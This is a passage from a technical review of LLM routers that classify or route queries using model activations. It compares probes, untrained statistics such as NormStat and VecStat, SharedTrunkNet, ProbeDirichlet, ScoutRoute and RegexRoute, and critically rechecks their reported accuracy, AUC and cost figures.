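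The untrained methods are convenient when a router's categories change often, because adding a category requires only that category's statistics. Retraining a probe also requires examples from all the old categories. For 1,000 categories on Qwen3-32B, Chen and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 20 gigabytes of stored data, mostly saved activations, while NormStat needs 1.7 megabytes.

### When length alone is enough

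A theorem in the same work describes two extreme cases, which can be pictured with two-coordinate vectors. Suppose mathematics tokens scatter around the point (3, 0) and code tokens around (0, 3), independently and with a standard deviation of 3 in each coordinate. Both centres are 3 from the origin and the scatter is the same in every direction, so the lengths have the same distribution for both subjects, and a classifier that uses only length can do no better than guessing.

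A classifier that compares the coordinates does much better. It mislabels 24 percent of single tokens, but only 0.2 percent of prompts with 16 tokens, because the scatter averages out. In general, for centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ at equal distance from the origin and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best classifier's error is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{T\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

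In the opposite case, both subjects scatter around (0, 0), with a standard deviation in each coordinate of 1 for mathematics and 2 for code. The average squared length is 2 for mathematics and 8 for code, and a vector's direction is unrelated to its subject. Using the individual coordinates therefore can't improve on using length alone.

In an intermediate case, half of the mathematics tokens scatter around (3, 0) and half around (−3, 0), while the code tokens are split the same way between (0, 3) and (0, −3). The lengths again have the same distribution, but now both subjects also average to (0, 0), so the cosine version of VecStat fails, as would any probe on averaged activations. The full VecStat still works because it also uses variances. With a standard deviation of 3 around each point, the first coordinate has a variance of 18 for mathematics and 9 for code.

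Real tokens are not independent, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that activations follow bell curves. The theorem shows that length can fail completely, but only experiments can show which example a given pair of subjects resembles.

According to a second theorem, the number of labelled examples VecStat needs to estimate a category's mean vector with a given total error grows in proportion to $d$, while the number NormStat needs does not grow with $d$. In practice, just 165 European history questions were enough examples of general text for VecStat to label every US history question correctly on all seven models.

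### From broad subjects to mathematical subfields

The broadest test has three categories: general text, mathematics and code. Each takes its examples from a single dataset, so a classifier could learn to recognise the dataset instead of the subject. The general text consists of history exam questions, the mathematics of school word problems from GSM8K, and the code of finished solutions from Magicoder rather than requests for programs.

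With Qwen3-32B, all the probes and untrained methods correctly labelled at least 95 percent of new questions from these sources. The table shows that model's results, in percent, on less familiar material and narrower categories. The subfield column is an average over seven areas of mathematics. RoBERTa does not use Qwen.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | Programming languages | Mathematical subfields | Prealgebra alone |
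|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probe | 86.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 57.9 |
| Last-token probe | 96.8 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 74.1 | 50.6 |
| Linear probe on averages | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.2 | 52.8 |
| NormStat | 97.9 | 24.6 | 57.0 | 35.1 | 0.1 |
| VecStat, KL | 96.6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 53.2 | 1.5 |
| VecStat, cosine | 96.8 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 56.7 | 3.0 |
| RoBERTa | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.2 | 51.9 |

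MATH500 consists of competition problems, which look quite different from GSM8K's stories about shopping and savings. The averaged probe scored between 64 and 87 percent on MATH500 in six of the seven models and 41 percent in the other, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its mean across the seven models was 71.3 percent, compared with 94.5 for the last-token probe, 90.3 for cosine VecStat and 89.3 for NormStat. The two probes have the same design and training examples, so the 23-point gap between them comes from the choice of pooling, and training is at most part of the reason for the averaged probe's lower scores.

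NormStat is weak at telling programming languages apart. With nine languages, its accuracy was 49 percent on Llama 3.2 1B and 57 percent on Qwen3-32B, compared with 11 percent for guessing. On Qwen3-32B, it recognised most shell scripts but only a quarter of the Java programs. This fits the theorem if different programming languages produce vectors of similar length in different directions. The other methods stayed near 99 percent, unsurprisingly, since keywords and punctuation identify a programming language almost at once. The abstract mentions Java versus Python as a harder task where trained classifiers do better, but VecStat trails them by only about one point.

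Trained classifiers have a clear advantage on mathematical subfields, where the labels come from the Competition Math dataset. They scored between about 50 and 90 percent depending on the subfield, while VecStat classified almost no prealgebra problems correctly. A likely reason is that prealgebra is a level of difficulty more than a subject. An easy problem about triangles counts as prealgebra but resembles geometry, so its statistics may well be closer to the geometry average than to the prealgebra average. A trained probe can learn to label such problems as prealgebra.

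RoBERTa scored 77.2 percent on the subfields, within two points of the averaged probe on Qwen3-32B, which has more than two hundred times as many parameters. On this task, the large model's activations therefore add very little to what a small text encoder can learn from the same examples.

Chen and colleagues also tried shorter inputs. On Qwen3-1.7B, VecStat came close to its best accuracy on the broad categories with only 32 tokens of the prompt, while NormStat needed about 128. Both were still competitive when they used only the first 12 of the model's 28 layers, so a router that only needs the broad subject could stop well before the end of prefill.

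### Prompts that are part mathematics and part code

For the next test, Chen and colleagues joined code and mathematics in one prompt at five ratios, from all code to all mathematics. In one example, a Swift function that calculates a width comes before a mathematics problem. The target probability of "mathematics" is the share of mathematics in the prompt. Each method's scores $s$ become a probability through

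$$P(\text{mathematics}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-(s_{\text{math}}-s_{\text{code}})/\tau\right)}$$

where the researchers fit the constant $\tau$ for each method. The table gives the root-mean-square error, so lower is better. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.354. Naming the larger part with complete certainty, and answering 50 percent for a tie, would score 0.158.

| Model | First part | NormStat | VecStat | Averaged probe | Last-token probe |
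|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Code | 0.254 | **0.129** | 0.238 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics | 0.253 | **0.100** | 0.141 | 0.279 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Code | 0.251 | **0.137** | 0.224 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Mathematics | 0.242 | 0.118 | **0.109** | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Code | 0.221 | **0.122** | 0.245 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 0.210 | **0.086** | 0.176 | 0.269 |
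| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Code | 0.249 | **0.240** | 0.243 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Mathematics | 0.246 | 0.234 | **0.171** | 0.286 |

VecStat is best in six of the eight rows, partly because it averages the token vectors. If a quarter of the tokens are mathematics and the two parts don't affect each other's vectors much, the mean vector lies about a quarter of the way from code to mathematics. The last-token probe doesn't average, and its error changes with the order of the parts. The fitted constant $\tau$ can stretch or compress a method's scores but can't shift them, so it can't correct a method that leans towards one subject. Fitting an offset as well might have helped the trained probes.

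Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that VecStat gives better uncertainty estimates, but the share of text on a subject can differ from the user's intent. Someone who pastes in a long program and then asks one question about probability may want only that question answered. The ideal estimate would then be close to 100 percent mathematics, however much code comes first, and VecStat's would be too low because it closely tracks the share of text.

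### Mathematics problems that look like code

The rewritten problems test the opposite skill, since the right answer requires ignoring the coding vocabulary. GPT-4o rewrote MATH500 at three levels and had to preserve every number, condition and answer. An invented example is a problem that asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. The Easy version would keep the wording almost unchanged but mention Python and ask what value the function solve() should return. The Medium version would start with a function header and then describe the triangle in prose. The Hard version would be a bug report about a faulty helper function, with a title, an example call and a reviewer's comment.

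The table gives the percentage of problems that each method labelled as mathematics, using Qwen3-32B for the probes and untrained methods.

| Method | Original | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probe | 86.9 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Last-token probe | 96.8 | 61.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| NormStat | 97.9 | 92.3 | 80.7 | 0.0 |
| VecStat, KL | 96.6 | 70.9 | 32.3 | 0.0 |
| VecStat, cosine | 96.8 | 64.9 | 30.3 | 0.0 |
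| RoBERTa | 42.3 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-Nano, asked directly | – | 93 | 64 | 34 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | – | 98 | 98 | 64 |

An Easy rewrite adds only two to five programming terms and a short wrapper, so most of the text is still the original problem. These additions can still change the label, even when a probe averages over all tokens, because a trained probe doesn't weigh all words equally. For example, a problem might have 50 tokens that each contribute +1 towards mathematics in a linear probe, plus 10 added tokens about code. If each added token contributes −1, the average is 0.67 and the label is still mathematics, but if each contributes −8, the average is −0.5 and the label changes to code.

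Training can easily produce such lopsided weights. GSM8K's stories contain hardly any programming terms and Magicoder's solutions are full of them, so vocabulary alone separates the two datasets. A probe would have to learn to distinguish solving a problem from writing a program only if the training examples included math problems worded with programming terms, or programming requests in ordinary prose.

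Routers that choose between a weak and a strong model have a similar problem. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, took three routers trained on human preferences and tested them on single-operation arithmetic problems, which the weak model could answer just as well. The routers sent 98 to 100 percent of these problems to the strong model. They detected the mathematics correctly, but its presence affected the routing more than the difficulty of the question did.

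### Are untrained methods really more robust?

NormStat's 92.3 percent needs to be read together with its result on HumanEval, a set of genuine programming tasks. With the same model, it labelled only 24.6 percent of those as code. HumanEval prompts consist of a function header and a description of what the function should do, which makes them look much like the Medium rewrites. A classifier that rarely labels such prompts as code will do well on disguised mathematics and badly on real programming. Combining the two results corrects for this:

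| Method | HumanEval labelled as code | Easy rewrites labelled as mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probe | 100.0 | 11.7 | 55.9 |
| Last-token probe | 100.0 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| NormStat | 24.6 | 92.3 | 58.5 |
| VecStat, KL | 99.4 | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| VecStat, cosine | 98.2 | 64.9 | 81.5 |

A program that answered "mathematics" every time would average 50, so NormStat is only 8.5 points better on Qwen3-32B. VecStat does much better, as does the trained last-token probe. With the Medium rewrites in place of the Easy ones, VecStat averages about 65 and the other three methods only 50 to 53.

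NormStat told mathematics from code on Llama 3.2 1B, where it labelled 91 percent of HumanEval as code and 88 percent of the Easy rewrites as mathematics, so it doesn't merely lean towards mathematics on every model. On Qwen3-8B, it labelled only 10 percent of HumanEval and 36 percent of the Easy rewrites correctly, and may have labelled many of these prompts as general text. Confusion matrices, which count how often each true category receives each label, would show whether it did, but Chen and colleagues report only the share of correct labels.

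Averages over all seven models don't clearly favour untrained methods either. On the Easy rewrites, the last-token probe scores 69 percent, cosine VecStat 65, NormStat 60, KL VecStat 52 and the averaged probe 17. On the Medium rewrites, NormStat scores 47 percent, cosine VecStat 43, the last-token probe 32, KL VecStat 29 and the averaged probe 9. The last-token probe is also erratic, and its Easy score on Qwen3-8B has a standard deviation of 32 points over three runs. But on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has no instruction tuning, it scores 70 percent on the Easy rewrites, while no untrained method exceeds 16.

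Where VecStat does better, it may be because it combines every linear module in the model rather than because it needs no training. The probes use only the last layer. A few added words might affect that layer more than the earlier ones, in which case a trained probe on all the layers would be more robust too. Running VecStat on the last layer alone, or training a linear probe on all of VecStat's inputs, would separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues varied the number of layers only for the ordinary prompts.

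The Hard rewrites also raise doubts about the labels. Chen and colleagues intend people to still recognise the rewrites as mathematics, but they report no test with human readers, and GPT-5 disagreed with the label more than a third of the time. Calling a bug report about a helper function a coding task isn't obviously a mistake, and a coding model might solve the triangle problem well. Chen and colleagues measure only labelling and never send the problems to a specialised model.

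### What the readouts may have missed

These methods all use every coordinate of the layers they read, so the results don't show whether a router that uses only selected neurons would be easier or harder to mislead. DFAMS also averages over the prompt, and its training could give too much weight to vocabulary in the same way, but its selected neurons might respond less to the added words.

Qwen3-32B's activations may contain signs of the mathematical task despite the score of zero on the Hard rewrites. GPT-5 identified most of the Hard problems, but Chen and colleagues don't report asking Qwen3-32B to classify them. If Qwen3-32B solves a disguised problem correctly, its activations must contain the relevant facts in some form, but a probe trained on ordinary stories and programs wasn't optimized to detect that form.

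Probes can pick up more than vocabulary when the training data are designed for it. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the last prompt token to predict whether a query needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for an action such as a booking. For half of their training data, they wrote queries for all eight combinations of these labels within the same scenario, so that the topic would not reveal the labels.

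They then wrote 220 misleading queries. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists, which sounds like a request for live data although the answer is in the question. Across four models, the probes got all three labels right for 58 to 62 percent of these queries, compared with 92 to 95 percent of ordinary queries, so misleading wording still caused many errors. Classifiers based on words, character sequences or a text encoder's embeddings got all three right for 36 to 39 percent of the misleading queries. The probes led these text-only classifiers by about 7 to 9 points on ordinary queries and by about 20 or more on misleading ones.

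Choo and colleagues also found that asking a model directly is not always better than probing it. With four worked examples in the prompt, the same models labelled only 54 to 69 percent of the ordinary queries correctly.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) gives stronger evidence that activations can encode what a user wants. Its messages come in pairs that end with the same words, in which, for example, someone presents a birdhouse they built. The preceding sentence either shows that the person is proud of it and wants recognition or asks for blunt criticism. Kwon trained a probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on an eighth. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe's accuracy rose from 74 percent at layer 6 to 100 percent at layer 24, while a classifier that counted words scored 48 percent, no better than guessing.

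The probe worked even when the person didn't state what they wanted. Across six models, it was 87 to 95 percent accurate at distinguishing pairs such as a present for the sender's mother and a piece for a portfolio, although word counts alone reached 65 percent. The doctor and student in DFAMS's ibuprofen example would have to supply this kind of context. Kwon read only the state just before the model's reply, and averaging over every token could obscure that signal with the wording of individual sentences.

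How much a probe appears to add also depends on the test set. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes for harmful requests beat text-only classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on one set of prompts but by as little as 0.03 on another. On the second set, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

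*Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) tests routers based on text patterns by rephrasing queries at random, which is a milder test because the new words needn't point to the wrong category. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tests text classifiers more strictly, using examples without the most distinctive keywords and test sets in which both categories have similar vocabulary. A test for mathematics and code could pair each disguised problem with a genuine programming request that uses the same function names and numbers, and count a pair as correct only if the classifier labels both prompts correctly. The averaged probe would fail this test by labelling nearly everything as code, and NormStat on Qwen3-32B would probably fail by missing most of the programming requests.

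## Predicting which model will answer correctly

A router does not need domain labels if it estimates the probability that each model in the pool will answer the query correctly. The NVIDIA router by Varshney and colleagues makes these estimates from hidden states during prefill. On three pools of models, its estimates ranked questions by likely success much better than those of routers based on text embeddings. However, its model choices were only slightly better, and on one pool the two kinds of router were about equally accurate.

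### Reading one model to predict another

Most earlier routers of this kind predicted a model's success from its own activations. That doesn't work for a model like GPT-5, whose activations outsiders can't see, and it takes a lot of compute for very large models. Varshney and colleagues therefore separate the encoder, an open model that reads the query, from the targets, the models whose success the router predicts.

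The router uses the encoder's hidden state at the last prompt token. It first reduces this vector to about 100 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps only the query's position along the directions in which hidden states vary most. This step ignores the labels that mark answers right or wrong, so it could discard a direction that predicts success if hidden states vary little along it.

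To choose a layer from the upper half of the encoder, the researchers calculate its Fisher separability:

$$J = \frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average vector for questions the target answered correctly, $\mu_0$ is the average for those it got wrong, and the denominator is the sum of the variances within the two groups. If the two averages are 1 apart in one layer and each group has a total variance of 1, $J$ is 0.5. If the averages are 2 apart in another layer but each group has a total variance of 8, $J$ is 0.25. The first layer has the higher $J$ because its groups overlap less.

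Fisher separability is a good way to choose a layer, but the choice hardly matters. Across 18 combinations of encoder and pool, the selected layer beat the average layer in the upper half of the encoder by 0.002 to 0.021 AUC, typically by about 0.005. Testing every layer and picking the best one for each target would have added at most another 0.0011 AUC.

The vectors selected for all the targets then go into SharedTrunkNet, a small network with one output per target. Training on all the targets together lets the network use evidence about one model's success to estimate the others'. The researchers train ten copies, keep the five that do best on validation data and average their predictions.

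### A routing decision with numbers

The router also needs to know what each answer will cost. It can't know the length of an answer in advance, so it uses the model's median answer length in the training data:

$$C_{k,q} = \frac{n_q^{\text{in}}\,r_k^{\text{in}}+\tilde n_k^{\text{out}}\,r_k^{\text{out}}}{10^6}$$

For query $q$ and model $k$, $n_q^{\text{in}}$ is the length of the query in tokens, $\tilde n_k^{\text{out}}$ is the median answer length, and the two $r$ values are prices per million tokens. The router rescales the cost so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest costs in the training data. If $p_k$ is model $k$'s estimated probability of a correct answer and $c_k$ is its rescaled cost, the router picks the model with the largest value of

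$$\text{score}_k = \lambda\,p_k-(1-\lambda)\,c_k$$

The operator sets $\lambda$ between 0 (always choose the cheapest) and 1 (ignore cost).

Here is an invented example with a query of 1,000 tokens and training costs from $0.001 to $0.101:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $1.25 / $10 | $0.25 / $1 |
| Median answer length | 4,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
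| Estimated cost | $0.04125 | $0.00225 |
| Rescaled cost | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Estimated chance of success | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | 0.20 | **0.30** |
| Score with λ = 0.8 | **0.56** | 0.49 |

Model A is more likely to be right, but the router chooses it only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.68. The cost estimate uses the same median answer length for every question, so it leaves out the extra cost of questions that need unusually long reasoning. The costs in the published results are based on the actual answer lengths.

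### Better rankings, similar choices

The frontier and small pools come from Li and colleagues' benchmark. The frontier pool has 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the small pool has models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Varshney and colleagues built the mixed pool, with models ranging from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-OSS 20B. The mixed pool's questions come from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard questions written by experts).

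The text-embedding rows below show the strongest of five such routers. Accuracies are percentages, and routing accuracy is for routers that ignore cost.

| | Frontier | Small | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Questions | 9,662 | 13,988 | 14,469 |
| Questions on which models disagree | 61.5% | 86.0% | 34.7% |
| Best single model | 65.4 | 71.2 | 82.2 |
| Oracle | 89.3 | 92.0 | 89.4 |
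| Mean AUC, text embeddings | 0.804 | 0.760 | 0.807 |
| Mean AUC, hidden states | **0.856** | **0.826** | **0.882** |
| Routing accuracy, text embeddings | 73.5 | 73.9 | 83.0 |
| Routing accuracy, hidden states | **76.1** | **75.3** | **83.4** |
| Share of oracle gap closed, text embeddings | 34.8% | 13.1% | 15.4% |
| Share of oracle gap closed, hidden states | **45.6%** | **20.4%** | **17.3%** |

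The paper's headline figure, 45.58 percent of the oracle gap closed, applies only to the frontier pool, where the router gained 10.9 of a possible 23.9 points. But the paper reports an oracle score of 89.3 percent, which should be 85.8 percent because all 11 models failed on 14.2 percent of the questions. With the lower oracle score, the router would have closed about 53 percent of the gap. Chance in selecting the test questions is an unlikely explanation for the discrepancy, since the researchers balanced the test set by how much the models agreed.

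The other headline figure, a cost saving of 74.31 percent, is relative to the most expensive model in the frontier pool. The router saved 50.9 percent relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, after accounting for the cost of running the encoder.

With each router at its best setting of $\lambda$, the hidden-state router was more accurate than the text-embedding router by 3.0 points on the frontier pool (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.3), 1.4 points on the small pool (0.0 to 2.5) and 0.1 points on the mixed pool (−0.7 to 0.8). Some of this lead may come from averaging five networks. Across ten training runs of single networks, the average lead on the small pool was only 0.15 points, and the text-embedding router was slightly ahead on the mixed pool, at 82.6 percent against 82.3.

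The AUC gain of 0.075 on the mixed pool therefore came with almost no gain in accuracy, probably because much of AUC reflects difficulty that all the models share. In this pool, all the models answered the same 52.5 percent of questions correctly, and all failed on another 12.8 percent. Suppose a predictor could sort questions perfectly into "all succeed", "some succeed" and "all fail", but had no other information. For a model that gets 75 percent of the questions right, its AUC would be 0.93. That is well above SharedTrunkNet's average, but the predictor couldn't choose between models.

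### A model's own activations have no special advantage

Varshney and colleagues report that another model's hidden states often predict a target's success better than its own do. The frontier pool can't show this, because none of its targets also served as an encoder. The mixed pool can, since six of its nine targets did. The table gives AUCs for simple linear probes:

| Target | Its own hidden states | Hidden states of Qwen3.5-122B | Expected for its own |
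|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.750 | 0.883 | 0.757 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.826 | 0.886 | 0.831 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.804 | 0.862 | 0.807 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.854 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.890 | 0.892 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.887 |

Qwen3.5-122B's hidden states predict the success of each of the other five models better than that model's own hidden states do. This alone doesn't rule out private self-knowledge, because Qwen could be a better encoder in general. The last column adjusts for encoder quality and for how easy each target is to predict. For example, GPT-OSS 20B's hidden states average an AUC of 0.823 over all nine targets, and its success is 0.008 easier to predict than the average target's. If its hidden states had no special advantage in predicting its own success, we would expect an AUC of about 0.831, but the actual value is 0.826. Over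 the six models, the actual values average 0.002 below the expected ones.

The useful information therefore seems to be mostly about the query and its difficulty, which any good encoder can represent. A model's own activations could still contain information that other encoders lack and these probes miss. The targets ran at their highest reasoning effort, and signs that a model is stuck may appear only after it has started working on the problem. Large differences between benchmarks could also hide a small advantage within each one.

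Whether hidden states beat text embeddings depends on the model that produces them. On the frontier pool, the best text-embedding router averaged 0.804. Probes on Nemotron Nano 30B and GPT-OSS 20B scored slightly lower, at 0.790 and 0.798, and GPT-OSS 120B about matched it at 0.805. The Qwen3.5 encoders did much better, with 0.842 for the 35B version and 0.850 for the 122B version, a gain of less than 0.01 from the larger model. Varshney and colleagues link these differences to the geometry of the hidden states, such as how many directions they spread over, but they haven't shown that the geometry causes them.

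### Difficulty or just the benchmark?

A router can get a high AUC by recognising which benchmark a question came from. In Li and colleagues' data, GPT-5 answers 87.4 percent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly but 26.3 percent of HLE questions. On an equal mixture of the two, a predictor that recognised only the benchmark would have an AUC of 0.81 for GPT-5, even though it could not distinguish between questions from the same benchmark.

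A question's source benchmark is also easy to recognise. A linear classifier that Torti and colleagues trained on text embeddings identified the source dataset correctly 99.97 percent of the time on RouterBench and 99.91 percent on SPROUT. Varshney and colleagues don't report AUC within single benchmarks for their main experiments, so we can't tell from their averages how well the router ranks questions from the same source.

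Routing accuracy on the frontier pool suggests that the router also distinguishes between queries within a benchmark. By Li and colleagues' figures, sending every query to the best model for its benchmark would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 29 points on LiveMathBench and 27 on τ²-Bench, but by at most 7.3 points on each of the other eight. That couldn't produce the router's overall gain of 10.9 points unless the first two benchmarks made up a large share of the queries. Text embeddings must allow some distinctions within benchmarks too, since the router that uses them gained 8.3 points.

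Two further tests used questions unlike those in training. In one, the researchers trained the router on the science and engineering questions in MMLU-Pro and tested it on 3,503 humanities and social science questions. The router chose a model that answered correctly 88.15 percent of the time, compared with 88.90 percent after training on the full mixed pool. The researchers call this 0.75-point loss the smallest of any router, but their results show smaller losses of 0.40 and 0.43 points for two text-based routers.

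The 88.90 percent figure is also a doubtful reference point. The test set for the whole mixed pool should contain only about 2,170 questions, so if the researchers kept the same split, the fully trained router had already seen at least 1,300 of the 3,503 questions it was tested on. The benchmark and its format also stayed the same, so this test gives little evidence of how the router would perform on new kinds of questions.

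In the other test, which is harder and more informative, the routers were trained without HLE and tested on 1,225 HLE questions. SharedTrunkNet's mean AUC was 0.637, while no text-embedding router exceeded 0.554. Recognising the benchmark can't help, because every test question comes from the same one. Hidden states therefore contain some information about success that carries over to an unseen benchmark, though far less than 0.882 suggests. Even the 0.637 may partly reflect subject and answer format, which vary within HLE, rather than difficulty alone.

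The chosen models answered 32.90 percent of these HLE questions correctly, the same as with GraphRouter, a text-based router. With HLE in the training data, SharedTrunkNet had reached 44.33 percent. The researchers don't give the accuracy of the best single model on these questions, so it's unclear whether routing helped.

Torti and colleagues also tested an adapted version of SharedTrunkNet on datasets held out of training, with the same encoder as their nearest-question router. They compared it with a much simpler method, Family Adaptation. A linear classifier estimates how strongly a query resembles each training dataset, and the router averages the models' records on those datasets accordingly. If a query looks 70 percent like GSM8K and 30 percent like MMLU, a model that scores 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second gets an estimate of 0.81. The scores below, like their earlier ones,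 include a penalty for cost:

| Router | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Family Adaptation, text embeddings | 0.701 | 0.760 |
| Family Adaptation, hidden states | **0.716** | 0.777 |
| Nearest questions, hidden states | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| SharedTrunkNet | 0.695 | **0.783** |

SharedTrunkNet does best on SPROUT but does worse than both simpler hidden-state methods on RouterBench. Family Adaptation uses only a query's resemblance to known datasets, so its good results suggest that this resemblance accounts for much of the benefit, even on unfamiliar datasets.

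### Combining layers: ProbeDirichlet

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, measured AUC separately for each benchmark. Their router, ProbeDirichlet, chooses between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 by predicting whether Llama will succeed, using Llama's own hidden states. It averages the hidden states over the prompt's tokens at every layer and then combines the layers:

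$$\hat z = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\bar\alpha_l\,z^{(l)}, \qquad \bar\alpha_l = \frac{\beta_l}{\sum_j\beta_j}$$

Here $z^{(l)}$ is the average for layer $l$, and training sets the values $\beta_l$. With three layers and values of 1, 2 and 5, the weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. During training, the router draws random weights from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of weights that add up to 1) whose mean is these weights, so that the probe doesn't depend on just a few layers. A linear probe then takes the combined vector as input.

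ProbeDirichlet's AUC averaged 0.687 across three benchmarks. Weighting all layers equally gave 0.680, and using the last layer alone gave 0.539. Using many layers clearly helped, but learning their weights added only 0.007, which could be chance because Wu and colleagues ran each experiment once.

A classifier on text embeddings averaged an AUC of 0.595 on the same benchmarks. On benchmarks absent from training, ProbeDirichlet averaged 0.655 and the text classifier 0.552, so hidden states keep an advantage even when recognising the benchmark can't help. These AUCs are much lower than the 0.83 to 0.88 that NVIDIA's router gets on mixtures of benchmarks. Mixing benchmarks may explain only part of that gap, because the models and questions also differ.

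The unfamiliar benchmarks also had close relatives in the training data. Magpie resembles Alpaca (both contain general instructions), MATH resembles Big-Math and MMLU-Pro resembles MMLU. Adding the training datasets one at a time shows how much this matters:

| Tested on | Trained on Alpaca | Alpaca and Big-Math | Alpaca, Big-Math and MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0.720 |
| Big-Math | 0.492 | 0.665 | 0.662 |
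| MMLU | 0.494 | 0.511 | 0.679 |
| Magpie (new) | 0.728 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| MATH (new) | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.739 |
| MMLU-Pro (new) | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.612 |

A probe trained only on Alpaca does well on Magpie but no better than guessing on Big-Math, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Adding Big-Math to the training data makes the probe work on mathematics but leaves its MMLU score near 0.5. Wu and colleagues see no interference between the datasets and suggest that hidden states encode a shared notion of difficulty. If the probe had learned such a notion from Alpaca, it should have worked at least partly on MMLU. The results fit better with hidden states that encode several separate signs of difficulty, each of which the probe has to learn from similar questions.

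### Word counts first, activations second: ScoutRoute

*ScoutRoute* (Bharucha and Pandhare, 2026) uses activations for only part of the decision. Its router first identifies a query's domain with a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted toward rarer words. The domains are four benchmarks: GSM8K, HumanEval, CommonsenseQA and MMLU. A small "scout" model then processes the query, and probes on its hidden states predict whether each of five candidate models will answer correctly.

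The router uses these probes only for GSM8K and HumanEval. For these benchmarks, it sends the query to a mathematics or coding specialist by default, and switches only if another model's predicted chance of success is higher by a set margin. For the other two benchmarks, it uses the scout's mean log probability, a measure of the scout's confidence. As published, this rule gives all five candidates the same score, so it doesn't specify which one to choose.

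| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.4% |
| Probes alone | 63.16% |
| Log probability alone | 65.02% |
| ScoutRoute | 67.80% |
| Oracle | 82.66% |

The percentages for all the methods except random choice correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 323, so ScoutRoute's choices led to 219 correct answers and those based on log probability alone led to 210. On a test this small, a lead of nine questions could easily be due to chance.

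The probes' decisions to route problems away from a specialist look questionable on HumanEval. The router kept 83 problems with the coding specialist, which solved 67 percent of them, and sent 32 to other models, which solved only five. Those 32 may have been harder, and Bharucha and Pandhare don't report how many the specialist would have solved.

A higher AUC didn't reliably mean better routing here either. With Qwen2.5-3B as the scout, the probes had an AUC of 0.823 and ScoutRoute answered 66.9 percent of the questions correctly. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the AUC fell to 0.682 but accuracy was slightly higher, at 67.2 percent.

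ScoutRoute has not been tested on new domains, since its training and test questions come from the same four benchmarks. Its first step would assign any unfamiliar query to one of those four. For example, it would label a question about tenancy as school mathematics, programming, common sense or MMLU, and that label would determine whether the router used the activation probes.

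## Replacing activations with text patterns

A router that reads activations has to run a language model on every query before routing it. *Routing Without Embeddings*, by researchers at Rice University, describes RegexRoute, a router that instead uses counts of simple text patterns, such as digits, capitalised words and short lines. With 128 patterns, its average routing accuracy on four benchmarks is 76.43 percent, compared with 76.41 percent for the best router that reads a language model's hidden states. The researchers found the patterns by studying a sparse autoencoder's features, so they needed a language model to build the router but not to run it.

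### What a sparse autoencoder does

In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder computes how active each feature in a long list is for a hidden state $h$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the hidden state from those values:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ sets small and negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the hidden state. Training minimises

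$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of active features})$$

although some versions penalise the sum of the values in $z$ instead. The first part keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second favours using few features. Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third alone, so training favours the third.

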